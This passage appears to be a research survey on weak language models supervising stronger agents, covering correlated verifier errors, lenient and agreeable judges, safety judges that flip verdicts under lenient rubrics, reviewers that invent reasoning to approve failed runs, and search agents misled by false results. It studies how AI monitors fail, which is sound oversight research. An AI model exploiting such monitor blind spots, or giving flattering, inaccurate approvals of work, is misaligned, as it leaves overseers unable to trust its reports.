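Zhou and colleagues found Qwen2.5-7B about as useful a verifier as GPT-4o in certain conditions, including when the solver was strong. As the solvers improved, both verifiers caught fewer errors and the difference between them shrank. With a strong solver, neither raised accuracy by more than about ten points at any level of difficulty. In language reasoning, both missed more than half of the strongest solver's errors, and Qwen2.5-7B caught more of them than GPT-4o did.

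If a strong and a weak model are both available, these results favour using the strong one as the reviewer. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B solved 93.8% alone and 95.4% when GPT-4o filtered its answers, while GPT-4o solved 95.2% alone. GPT-4o used an average of 193 tokens when reviewing and 482 when solving. That arrangement saves money, but it doesn't help when the strongest available model is the one that needs supervision.

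Repeated reviews by a weak verifier usually catch fewer errors than independent reviews would. Suppose the strong solver's answers in the table had to pass ten reviews whose mistakes were independent. By the odds rule, 94% of the answers that passed would be right, though the reviews would also discard 40% of the right answers. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) attributes the usual shortfall to differences between errors. A verifier is more likely to approve some wrong answers than others, and it approves some nearly every time. In the extreme case, a verifier with an error-catch rate of 0.17 always catches the same 17% of errors and always misses the rest, so ten reviews catch no more errors than one review does. To find out how many errors the verifier consistently misses, researchers have to test it on the solver's own errors, because it may do much better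 on invented ones.

### Mistakes that both models make

A verifier that solves the problem and compares answers will approve a wrong answer whenever both models make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied 71 models answering four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models.

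Kim and colleagues also used the most accurate model from each company as the answer key for all the others. Each of these judges overrated less accurate models because it marked shared mistakes as right, and underrated more accurate ones because it marked their right answers wrong whenever its own were wrong. A weak supervisor that only compared final answers should therefore reject many of a strong agent's correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B instead approved 83% of Qwen3-32B's errors in mathematics, where wrong answers can take almost any value and seldom match by chance, probably because it read the solver's reasoning and accepted it, as it did with the primes.

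Judges also favour models that resemble them when they mark written answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two models as

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. All nine judges in their test gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B right on 71% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B on 67%. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the two scored 41% and 51%. Among 130 models, those with higher accuracy also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

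These results suggest choosing a supervisor from a different family of models, and Lu and colleagues tested this idea with 37 models on nine kinds of task. Verification helped least when a model checked its own answers and most when the verifier came from another family. Models that were better at solving the tasks approved more of the wrong answers from themselves and others in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. Recent models may gain little from checking their own work because they already do it while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

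Part of the difference between 68% and 17% may also be due to model family, since Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer and Llama-3.1-8B comes from a different one. The solver's strength must still matter, because verifiers from other families also caught fewer errors as solvers improved.

Choosing a reviewer from a different company may help less with the newest models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose correctly about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07.

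Small models also make many mistakes of their own, which limits their promise as supervisors despite that low figure. The leading judges were right on about 89% of the pairs and the small ones on 66%. These accuracies and a correlation of 0.07 imply that over 100 pairs, a small judge would disagree with about six of a leading judge's 11 wrong choices and about 29 of its 89 right ones. It would catch more than half of the errors, but over four in five of its objections would be mistaken. Keeping only the choices on which both judges agreed would raise accuracy from 89% to about 93%, but would discard 35 of every 100. These are rough estimates from averages, and choosing between two responses is a different task from reviewing an agent's work.

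To keep a supervisor from following the agent's reasoning, one could have it answer the question before seeing that reasoning. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different families solve each problem independently, then selected the answer most of them gave. This answer was right on 56.7% of 30 competition problems, the highest accuracy any selector could have reached with the same candidate answers. Accuracy was 36.7% when selecting the most common answer from one model's 12 attempts, and 30.0% when having that model score its own attempts.

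Such a panel cannot detect a mistake that all its members share. In Liu's model, the chance that M models agree on one wrong answer is sᴹ times the chance that all of them are wrong, where s is the probability that a mistaken model gives the most popular wrong answer. The measured rate was zero on the competition problems, 3.0% on graduate science questions and 14.3% on a knowledge test with ten options per question. The method may therefore work less well for factual questions than for mathematics. All the panel's members were also capable models, so the experiment doesn't show that one weak model's independent answer would be as useful.

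### When there are search results to check against

Answers to factual questions are among the hardest to verify without documents. Lu and colleagues found smaller gains on knowledge questions than on mathematics and logic puzzles, and point out that checking a fact takes essentially the same knowledge as supplying it. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) adds that a calculation can contradict itself, while an explanation of a factual answer makes a series of claims that each need outside evidence. The models in that study did not reliably detect factual errors until a fact-checker supplied that evidence. A search agent's record already contains some of the evidence, so a weak supervisor may catch more of its errors than the closed-book results suggest.

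An experiment with answer keys shows how large the benefit could be. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had models grade answers to questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance, and compared the grades with those of human experts. GPT-4o's agreement score was 0.46 on questions it could answer itself and 0.21 on those it could not. When it was given a correct answer written by a person, the scores rose to 0.59 and 0.67, so it no longer did worse on the questions it could not answer. Qwen2.5-7B with human-written answers agreed with the experts more than GPT-4o did with answers it had written itself. But a search result is less helpful than an answer key, because the supervisor still has to find the relevant sentence, work out what it implies, and notice if something is missing.

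Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, separated finding evidence from using it. They had a nine-billion-parameter model check 293 claims, first against small collections built from the evidence that human annotators had used. One search was enough to retrieve complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still labelled 34 claims "not enough information" when they should have been marked supported or refuted, although it had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model declined to decide on 15 of the 33. For the other 18, it gave a verdict that the program's consistency rules overturned.

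One claim was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The model read a passage that contradicts this, reasoned correctly that the claim was false, and then wrote "supported" in the verdict field. The program found no passage that supported the claim, so it changed the verdict to "not enough information". A supervisor that outputs a single word such as "Continue" could make a similar mistake, which is a reason to record its reasoning as well.

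When the system had to search the full collections, including some 20 million Wikipedia passages, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. So if a supervisor can't search, the share of errors it catches will depend partly on the agent's searches.

Models may also disregard evidence that conflicts with what they have memorized. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges often failed to follow a reference answer when it contradicted their own knowledge. The researchers created these conflicts by swapping in false references, so the judges were often right about the facts when they ignored their instructions. But if a supervisor wrongly remembered Edith Marren's birthplace as Kesten, the same behavior might lead it to reject the correct answer, Tolby, even when given the passage that supports it.

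Showing the verifier the agent's search results could help it catch more errors, but a stronger agent's errors could still be harder to catch. A stronger agent will probably make fewer mistakes that a passage plainly contradicts, such as answering "Kesten", and a larger share of its remaining errors will resemble opening the painter's page. Researchers could measure this by repeating Zhou and colleagues' comparison with search agents of different strengths and showing the verifier each agent's search results along with its answer.

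## What encouraging and lenient supervisors let through

Weaker supervisors miss many errors because they cannot recognize them. They may also approve errors they could have caught, and the instructions in HAPS push them toward approval. Tian and colleagues' prompt tells the teacher to "be an encouraging teacher most of the time" and to use Continue more often unless the student is completely wrong.

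In the same prompt, Continue means that the student made a good decision, and Rethink means that its last step was wrong. A partly wrong search should therefore get Rethink, but the encouraging instruction favours Continue. Suppose the student in the lighthouse example searches for Edith Marren and gets the page on the painter. The name matches, the page gives a birthplace, and looking for Marren was the right idea. A teacher that saves Rethink for complete failures could reasonably approve this step, and the student would then answer with the painter's birthplace. Such cases are probably common, because the retriever always returns something.

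The instruction does not rule out objections, since Mistral chose Rethink three times in a row in the Pete Rose example. But Tian and colleagues did not test the prompt without the instruction. Their ablations (tests that remove or change one part of a system) cover the router and the generated parameters. The prompt for the MMLU teacher lacks the encouraging instruction, but that teacher also has a different task and different powers, so comparing the two benchmarks would not isolate the instruction's effect.

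Similar wording has had large effects elsewhere. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) compares four models' verdicts on the same items under a strict and a lenient rubric. The lenient rubric changed 32% of Claude Haiku's verdicts and 70.5% of DeepSeek-V3.2's, almost all from unsafe to safe. Verdicts on ambiguous items changed more often than verdicts on clear ones, by 3 to 20 percentage points, but every model changed its verdict on at least 30% of the clear items. The judges were following instructions, since the lenient rubric moved the line between safe and unsafe. Even so, an instruction meant for borderline steps might also affect a teacher's verdicts on plainly wrong steps.

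### Olympiad proofs marked step by step

Some of the best data on lenient step-by-step review come from mathematics. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 80 problems from ten recent olympiads and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write proofs in separate steps. They kept 200 proofs with 1,860 steps. Fifty-two annotators, most with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, marked every step, and each proof went through three rounds of review. The annotators marked a step wrong if it rested on an earlier mistake, even if its own logic was sound. By this standard, 58% of the steps were correct. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 proofs were correct in every step.

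Pandit and colleagues then had 29 models mark the same steps. The table gives the rates for seven of them and for an imaginary verifier that approves everything. The last three columns are calculated from the rates.

| Verifier | TPR | TNR | Steps approved | Accuracy (58% of steps correct) | Accuracy if 95% were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 64% | 88% | 93.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 78.6 | 60% | 84% | 87.7% |
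| gpt-oss-20B | 93.1 | 57.3 | 72% | 78% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 | 80% | 75% | 94.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2 | 14.1 | 93% | 63% | 94.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4 | 10.1 | 95% | 61% | 94.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4 | 13.2 | 85% | 55% | 80.9% |
| Approves everything | 100 | 0 | 100% | 58% | 95.0% |

GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B each approved more than 90% of steps and missed at least six in seven errors. Pandit and colleagues write that Claude Sonnet 4 overwhelmingly labels steps as correct, but that description fits the other two models better, since Claude Sonnet 4 approved 80% of steps and caught 44% of the wrong ones. Verifiers that were worse at solving hard problems generally caught a smaller share of errors. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors easiest to catch in proofs by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three at writing proofs. Zhou and colleagues found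 the same pattern on easier problems.

The marking rule makes the verifiers look somewhat more lenient than they are. If a verifier misses a mistake in step 3, and steps 4 to 9 follow logically from it, the verifier counts as missing seven wrong steps. Pandit and colleagues also counted a faulty proof as caught if the verifier rejected any of its steps, which raises the error-catch rate to 59% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 20% for GPT-4.1. Errors in a search run can spread in the same way. Once the agent has opened the painter's page, its later steps may be logical.

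### Why plain accuracy hides leniency

Lenient verifiers have low accuracy on these proofs because 42% of the steps are wrong. GPT-4.1 judges 63% of steps correctly, and GPT-5 judges 88% correctly. If 95% of the steps were correct, and each verifier still approved the same share of correct steps and caught the same share of errors, GPT-4.1 would be slightly more accurate than GPT-5, even though it catches only 14% of errors and GPT-5 catches 79%. The verifier that approves everything would have the highest accuracy, at 95%. A lenient supervisor will therefore look better by this measure as the agent makes fewer errors.

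In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right about 90.7% of the time, while a judge that approved everything would be right about 92.5% of the time.

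Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed it least, rejecting 53.5% of the invalid feedback, but it also accepted the smallest share of the valid feedback (83.8%). At those rates, it would reject about 40 of 1,000 pieces of feedback correctly and about 150 by mistake. A stricter judge may therefore cause more trouble in practice, although it catches more than twice as many errors.

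Newer models also differ a good deal in leniency. When three models judged the same assertions in the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5% of them, GPT-5.4 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41.7%. Pass rates alone don't show which model judged most accurately.

### Unwilling to object or unable to see the error

Two supervisors can approve the same share of work for different reasons. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates how well an observer can tell two things apart (sensitivity, d′) from how readily it gives one of the two answers (the criterion, c). For a supervisor deciding whether to approve,

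d′ = z(TPR) − z(1 − TNR)

c = −½ [z(TPR) + z(1 − TNR)],

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A supervisor with d′ = 0 cannot tell right steps from wrong ones. A negative c means that it leans towards approval.

By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-7B were equally lenient in the olympiad test (c = −1.06 for both), but sensitivity (d′) was 1.80 for Claude and −0.10 for Qwen. If Claude kept its sensitivity and became as strict as GPT-5 (c = −0.39), it would catch about 69% of the wrong steps instead of 44%, and would still approve 90% of the right ones. If Qwen became stricter, it would reject more steps, but it would reject right and wrong ones at about the same rate. GPT-4.1 was both more lenient (c = −1.59) and less sensitive (d′ = 1.03) than Claude. These calculations assume that the evidence for right and wrong steps follows two normal curves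 with the same spread, which is at best roughly true of proofs.

Pandit and colleagues told the verifiers to mark any step that contained or rested on an error as incorrect, so encouraging instructions can't explain the leniency in this test. Training may explain some of it, because developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their replies, and a model might learn that people like approval. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) suggest this in *Let's Think in Two Steps* as one cause of the leniency they found in models that review agents, but they did not test it. Those models were lenient even when they saw only screenshots and actions, with no text from the agent, so they were not simply agreeing with persuasive writing.

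*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) provides some indirect support. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, mostly shifted the models' criterion and barely changed their sensitivity, as one would expect if training made models more agreeable without making them less perceptive. However, the paper measured the models' confidence in their own factual answers, not their reviews of other models' work. A better test would compare how the same model marks the same steps before and after training on people's ratings.

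Inability is easier to demonstrate, as with Qwen2.5-7B, but it doesn't have to lead to approval. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o rejected about half of the right answers to the hardest problems, often after getting the problems wrong itself. Most olympiad proofs have no short answer to compare, so a verifier that finds no fault will tend to approve. In one proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input, and the verifier, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, marked the step correct. A search step is more like a proof, because the teacher looks for something wrong with a passage and will probably choose Continue if nothing stands out.

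Step-by-step review may also make a supervisor more lenient as the run goes on, because it can see its earlier reviews. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) reports this effect for verifiers that have seen earlier rounds of checking and repair. A HAPS teacher has a summary of earlier rounds, so it might become more lenient too.

### Which remedies make reviewers stricter, and which make them better

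Andrade and colleagues tested several remedies on agents that use websites. In one task from VisualWebArena, the agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. It searched for the product, put one in the cart without comparing prices, and stopped without checking out. The reviewers approved this failed run and wrote reasoning to justify it.

The agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, completed 47% of the tasks. As reviewers, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite caught only 26% of the failed runs, while GPT-5 caught 71%. Reviewers were generally more lenient when they were weaker or when the agent was stronger.

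The next table shows how the remedies worked when Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed these runs. The sensitivity column is calculated from the two rates.

| Method | TPR | TNR | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason first, then choose success, partial success or failure | 90 | 47 | 1.2 |
| The same with only success or failure | 90 | 36 | 0.9 |
| Majority of eight reviews | 92 | 48 | 1.4 |
| Criteria written for these tasks | 83 | 53 | 1.0 |
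| Longer reasoning | 90 | 55 | 1.4 |
| State expectations first | 84 | 71 | 1.5 |

The written criteria made the reviewer stricter but no better at telling success from failure. Stricter instructions help when a reviewer can detect errors but lets them pass. They don't improve its ability to detect them.

Offering only two labels made the reviewer more lenient. Andrade and colleagues counted the middle label, partial success, as failure, so it had let the reviewer reject an attempt without calling it a failure. In HAPS, a third verdict for sensible searches that did not find what the student needs might catch some of the borderline steps that an encouraging teacher would otherwise approve.

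The most effective remedy used two separate requests. In the first, the reviewer saw only the task and the opening screen, and described how someone would normally do such a task. In the second, it judged the run using that description. A single request for both worked less well, because the reviewer fitted its description to the run it was judging. For the lighthouse question, a supervisor could write down that the question requires a page about an architect before it sees the page about the painter.

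This method helped the weaker reviewer less and mainly made it stricter. Flash-Lite's error-catch rate rose from 26% to 42%, but its acceptance rate fell from 91% to 84%, so its sensitivity barely changed (0.7 before and 0.8 after).

A rule that the reviewer must find evidence for each approval also seems sensible, because in one of Andrade and colleagues' examples the reviewer approved an answer that nothing in the run supported. But giving reviewers a web-search tool to check facts helped less than asking them for their expectations first. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes the opposite danger, in which longer records of an agent's procedure made model overseers more likely to reject correct work. This was partly because the records listed more steps to verify and the overseers treated missing evidence as a fault. A rule about evidence would therefore need to distinguish claims that the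 search results contradict from claims they don't mention.

Using several judges helps less than one might hope. A majority vote of Jain and colleagues' 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting an item when at least four judges called it invalid raised this to 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. But 26% of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges, so no way of counting their votes could catch it. Running 14 judges at every step would also cost too much for a supervisor that is meant to be cheap.

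The difficulty is that judges tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 between the votes in juries that used a single Qwen3 model, and 0.66 to 0.71 in similar MiniMax juries. If n votes have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Five votes with a correlation of 0.95 are therefore worth 1.04 votes, and five with a correlation of 0.7 are worth 1.3. Panels of different models should do better. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), bias fell as judges were added, but the second judge made the most difference.

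Longer reasoning helped more than extra votes in the olympiad test as well. Pandit and colleagues scored verifiers by the harmonic mean of the two rates, which is low if either rate is low. gpt-oss-20B's score rose from 60 to 71 when it reasoned at length, but combining up to 16 of its quick verdicts hardly changed it. This suggests that some apparent inability comes from too little reasoning, which is encouraging for the use of small supervisors, though longer reasoning takes more computation at every step.

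### When leniency is the better policy

Catching more errors helps only if the agent responds well to rejections. In a hypothetical example, an agent takes 100 steps, 20 of them wrong. A strict supervisor rejects 14 wrong steps and 16 right ones, while a lenient supervisor rejects 4 wrong steps and, on average, 1.6 right ones. If the agent repairs 40% of the rejected wrong steps, the number of rejected right steps it spoils determines which supervisor leaves fewer errors.

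| | Strict supervisor | Lenient supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps repaired | 14 × 0.40 = 5.6 | 4 × 0.40 = 1.6 |
| Right steps spoiled, at 15% | 16 × 0.15 = 2.4 | 1.6 × 0.15 = 0.2 |
| Net gain, at 15% | +3.2 | +1.4 |
| Right steps spoiled, at 50% | 16 × 0.50 = 8.0 | 1.6 × 0.50 = 0.8 |
| Net gain, at 50% | −2.4 | +0.8 |

The strict supervisor is better than the lenient one only if the agent keeps most of its correct work when challenged. Moving from lenient to strict adds 10 correct rejections, which repair 4 more steps, but also 14.4 mistaken rejections. The change therefore helps only if the agent spoils fewer than 4/14.4, or 28%, of the right steps that the supervisor rejects. If the agent spoils more than 35% of them, the strict supervisor does more harm than good. With the lenient supervisor, repairs would offset the damage even if the agent spoiled every right step that the supervisor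 rejected.

These two supervisors are about equally good at telling right steps from wrong ones, with d′ of 1.4 and 1.2. A supervisor that was better at this would avoid most of the trade-off. With GPT-5's rates on the olympiad proofs, a supervisor would gain 5.6 steps if the agent spoiled 15% of the rejected right steps, and 4.0 if it spoiled 50%. Leniency is therefore mainly a way to limit the damage when a better supervisor isn't available.

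Andrade and colleagues' live test gives rough, realistic values. Their reviewer, the same model as the agent, read the run whenever the agent tried to finish and could send the agent back to work with written feedback. The agent completed 45% of the VisualWebArena tasks alone, 46% with the ordinary lenient reviewer, and 54% when the reviewer stated its expectations first. That stricter reviewer wrongly rejected successful runs on 7.4% of the tasks, but the agent then failed on only 0.8% of the tasks, or about 11% of those wrongly rejected runs. In one of these failures, the user would have accepted an answer for either Ohio or Pennsylvania, but the reviewer insisted on the cheapest option across both states, and the agent ran out of steps comparing them.

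The reviewer should have caught failures on about 39% of the tasks, and 10% of all tasks improved, so the repair rate was probably about 26%. With those two values, the strict supervisor in the invented example gains about 1.9 steps and the lenient one 0.9. Correction worked fairly well on these agents, perhaps because the feedback was specific and their prompt told them to revise only if they judged it appropriate. MiniMax, which lost almost half of its successes when a small critic interrupted it, would have done better with a supervisor that rarely objected.

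The encouraging instruction may therefore suit HAPS. A student with three searches loses one of them if a mistaken Rethink makes it replace a useful search, and a student that repeats its query after a justified Rethink gains nothing from it. To test this, Tian and colleagues would need to run the same pairs with and without the instruction and count how often the students repaired or spoiled a step after a Rethink.

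The calculation also leaves out a possible harm of leniency. It counts a wrong step that the supervisor approves as no worse than one that nobody reviewed. But after reading the teacher's "Continue", the student may trust the painter's page more than it would have alone.

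## What happens when misleading search results go unchallenged

The harm from a wrongly approved page depends on how well the agent would have done without it. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Don't Blindly Trust It* by keeping the agent loop fixed and changing only the search results. The experiment measures the harm from an error that a supervisor would have to catch, but it doesn't test supervision, because no second model reviewed the agent's work.

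The agents used the ReAct loop and had up to eight steps per question. They searched the easier version of HotpotQA, which includes extra pages, called distractors, that cover related topics but lack the needed facts. The table gives F1 on 300 questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 100 questions for GPT-4o.

| What the searches returned | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful results | 44.8 | 65.8 |
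| No results, so the agent had to rely on memory | 22.3 | 52.7 |
| Shuffled results (text from the question's other pages) | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| Plausible results (distractors only) | 9.5 | – |
| A distractor first, then sound results | 39.1 | – |

Faithful results doubled Qwen's score, but with misleading results both models scored far lower than with no results. The same order appeared with Llama-3.1-8B, on a fact-checking test called FEVER, and in a small trial with a calculator that gave wrong answers. A better retriever raised Qwen's score with faithful results to 54.9 but hardly changed the scores with no results or with shuffled results.

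Most of these conditions are harsher than ordinary searching because every search result in them is misleading. A supervisor would more often face something like the condition in the last row, where one search goes wrong and the next ones work. Qwen lost only 5.7 points in that condition.

### Wrong answers and unfinished runs

Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to agents that trust misleading results too much, but some of it may come from agents that never answered. With shuffled results, GPT-4o averaged 7.81 steps out of a maximum of eight, so at least 81 of the 100 runs used all eight. An agent that searches for that long is probably treating the results as useless, but it has not answered from memory, which would have scored 52.7. On FEVER, Qwen's accuracy with shuffled results was 11.0%, well below chance for three labels, which also suggests missing answers. As with MiniMax,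 forcing a best guess on the last step might recover much of the loss.

Agents also repeat false results. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) changed the answers in web search results to false ones and tested 14 models. The models gave the false answer in 68.0% of runs when it was easy to confuse with the right one, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one, and in 12.6% when it was unrelated to the question. Plausible false answers replaced 56.4% of the answers that the models got right without searching. In a smaller test of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, that figure was between 33% and 40%.

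Irrelevant text therefore seems mainly to waste an agent's steps, while plausible text mainly leads to wrong answers. A page about the wrong Edith Marren is plausible, and the steps the agent takes based on it will look orderly to a supervisor.

A supervisor also cannot assume that an agent will correct itself after expressing doubt. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, Qwen failed more often when its first thought was long and full of hedges. Yang and colleagues found that in 59.3% of the search runs where Qwen3-235B gave the false answer in its reasoning mode, it had first mentioned a conflict. Across the search and calculation tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that contained a false result included a warning to the user.

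### When only the first result is wrong

Zhang and colleagues also corrupted just the first search result. With Qwen, this did a large share of the damage done by corrupting every result. They call this concentrated anchoring, in which an early mistake steers the run before later evidence can correct it. GPT-4o was much less affected by one bad first result, and its performance collapsed only when the bad results continued.

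The anchoring result is hard to reconcile with Qwen's 39.1 in the table. In both cases only the first search was wrong, but Qwen's score fell about a seventh as much as it did when every result was shuffled. The kind of false text may matter, since an agent that opens a coherent page about the wrong person can see the title and search again.

GPT-4o's robustness may come more from memory than from judgement. For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built collections of articles about invented events and removed the questions that GPT-5 could answer without searching. They then put one false article at the top of the first search's results. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 27.2% to 3.8%, and GPT-5's from 65.1% to 18.2%, although true articles were available and the agents could make up to 100 rounds of tool calls. GPT-5 hardly searched more than usual (6.61 calls against 6.45). The accuracy of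 a small group of people with the same search tool fell only from 98% to 93%.

The false articles contained invented studies and statistics, so they were more persuasive than Zhang and colleagues' distractors. Even so, the contrast suggests that a strong agent resists a bad first result best when it already knows the answer. It needs a supervisor most when it doesn't. A weaker model probably won't know the answer either, so the supervisor has to notice that no second source supports the claim.

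Even the order of the results can matter. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave ten models a first page of search results with one document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. Putting the wrong one first raised the rate of wrong answers by 26.0 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had only three tool calls, enough for one search and two documents, so they often had one source for each answer. With little reason to prefer either, they may have partly used the order to break the tie.

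When the wrong document came first, the two models failed in different ways. Opus 5 opened the right document in only 58 of 200 runs. It never gave the wrong answer in those runs, but it gave the wrong answer in 43% of the other 142. Sol nearly always opened the right document and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of those runs. An instruction from the supervisor to open the second result might therefore help Opus 5, but it would do little for Sol.

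### Rejecting a bad result without replacing it

One of two simple repairs that Zhang and colleagues tested was a prompt warning the agent that search results might be unreliable. With 30%, 50% or 70% of the results corrupted, the prompt raised Qwen's F1 by 2.9 to 5.7 points and Llama's by 1.4 to 4.6. Yang and colleagues had similarly modest success when they told models to compare search results with their existing knowledge. The models adopted false results 67.6% of the time instead of 75.4%, but their accuracy with correct results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%.

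The second repair ran each search twice. If the two results shared at least half of their distinct words, the program passed the result to the agent. Otherwise, it returned a no-results message. This check caught 100% of corrupted results, which few supervisors could match, but it helped Qwen only slightly and made Llama perform worse.

| Share of results corrupted | Qwen, change in F1 | Llama, change in F1 | Results that passed the check (Qwen) |
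|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.5 | −1.7 | 51% |
| 50% | +3.6 | −3.3 | 23% |
| 70% | +5.9 | −4.8 | 8% |

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that an agent that rejects a search result has to rely on what it can do without one. They divided the questions by whether Qwen could answer them from memory, without tools. At 70% corruption, the check raised the success rate by 27.4 points on the 73 questions Qwen could answer and lowered it by 1.3 points on the other 227. Llama scored only 2.9 without search results, so it had almost nothing to fall back on. The gain on questions Qwen knew is too large to be chance. The harm on the others is less certain, and the results did not consistently meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance for claiming both effects.

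The check also rejected much sound evidence. If it passed a result only when both searches returned sound text, and corruption affected each search independently, it would pass 0.7², 0.5² and 0.3² of the results, or 49%, 25% and 9%. The actual shares were very close. A sound result therefore had only about a 70%, 50% or 30% chance of reaching the agent. By the measures used for supervisors, the check had a perfect error-catch rate but a low acceptance rate for correct work. Fewer mistaken rejections would probably have helped more, perhaps even with Llama, so the weak fallback is not the only reason for the small gains.

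Supplying better evidence can help much more than rejecting bad evidence. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) tested search agents that began with their own earlier wrong answer in the conversation. When the researchers put a page containing the right answer at the top of the first results, the agents often did not open it. Giving the agents the decisive passage itself, rather than a neutral one, raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron. The test had only 25 or 26 questions per model. Even with the decisive passage, Nemotron used up its searches and gave no answer in 19 of 51 runs.

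Those passages came from a benchmark with labelled evidence. A weak supervisor that can't search has no source of such passages, but it can sometimes point to evidence that the agent has overlooked. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), an analysis of failed runs by search agents, the right answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text in 25.0% of the failures.

### What the first search predicts

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether they could predict from the first search that a run would fail. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on features such as the number of words the question shares with the returned title, the length of the query, and the hedges in the agent's first thought. On questions not used in training, it separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.796 for Qwen and 0.849 for Llama. A simple program could calculate these features, so a supervisor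 would not need to be a capable model to use them.

But the runs in this test had faithful, shuffled or plausible results, and a predictor could score well just by recognising which type it was looking at. Suppose that Qwen's success rates matched its F1 scores and each type had the same number of runs. About 76% of the successes and 23% of the failures would then have faithful results. A program that knew only whether the results were faithful would have an AUROC of

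(1 + 0.76 − 0.23)/2 ≈ 0.77,

nearly as high as the real predictor's 0.796. Without the shuffled runs, the same calculation gives 0.72, and the predictor reached 0.751.

When the first result was always a distractor and later ones were sound, the predictor's AUROC fell to 0.516, close to chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that later evidence repaired many of the runs. A predictor that mainly detects bad first results would also be expected to score near chance in this condition, because every run had one.

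*Continue or Restart?* (2026) found a similar limit in 147,002 runs of coding agents, where the opening steps barely helped predict which attempts at the same task would fail. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also found that early monitors performed near chance when comparing attempts at the same task, but that the signal became stronger later in the run. A supervisor may therefore be able to tell from the first search that a page is wrong, but not that the run will fail.

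### Why the first step is both informative and risky

The small critic hurt HotpotQA results by interrupting at steps 0 and 1, even though the first step looks like the best place to intervene if a bad first page can steer a whole run. Looking at what the critic was interrupting makes these two findings easier to reconcile.

The critic mostly spoiled runs in which the agent had answered correctly from memory, where there was little or no evidence to judge, and it interrupted almost indiscriminately. In one pass through 100 questions, Vasudev and colleagues counted three or more interruptions on 78, which must include at least 36 of the 58 that Qwen answered correctly alone. Objecting to a page about a painter when the question is about an architect is different, because the objection rests on evidence and doesn't require the agent to doubt an answer it already knows.

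Whether an objection helps also depends on the quality of the searches. With shuffled results, Qwen2.5-7B had almost no right answers that an objection could turn wrong. By the break-even rule, an objection that helps with a bad retriever could therefore do harm with a good one.

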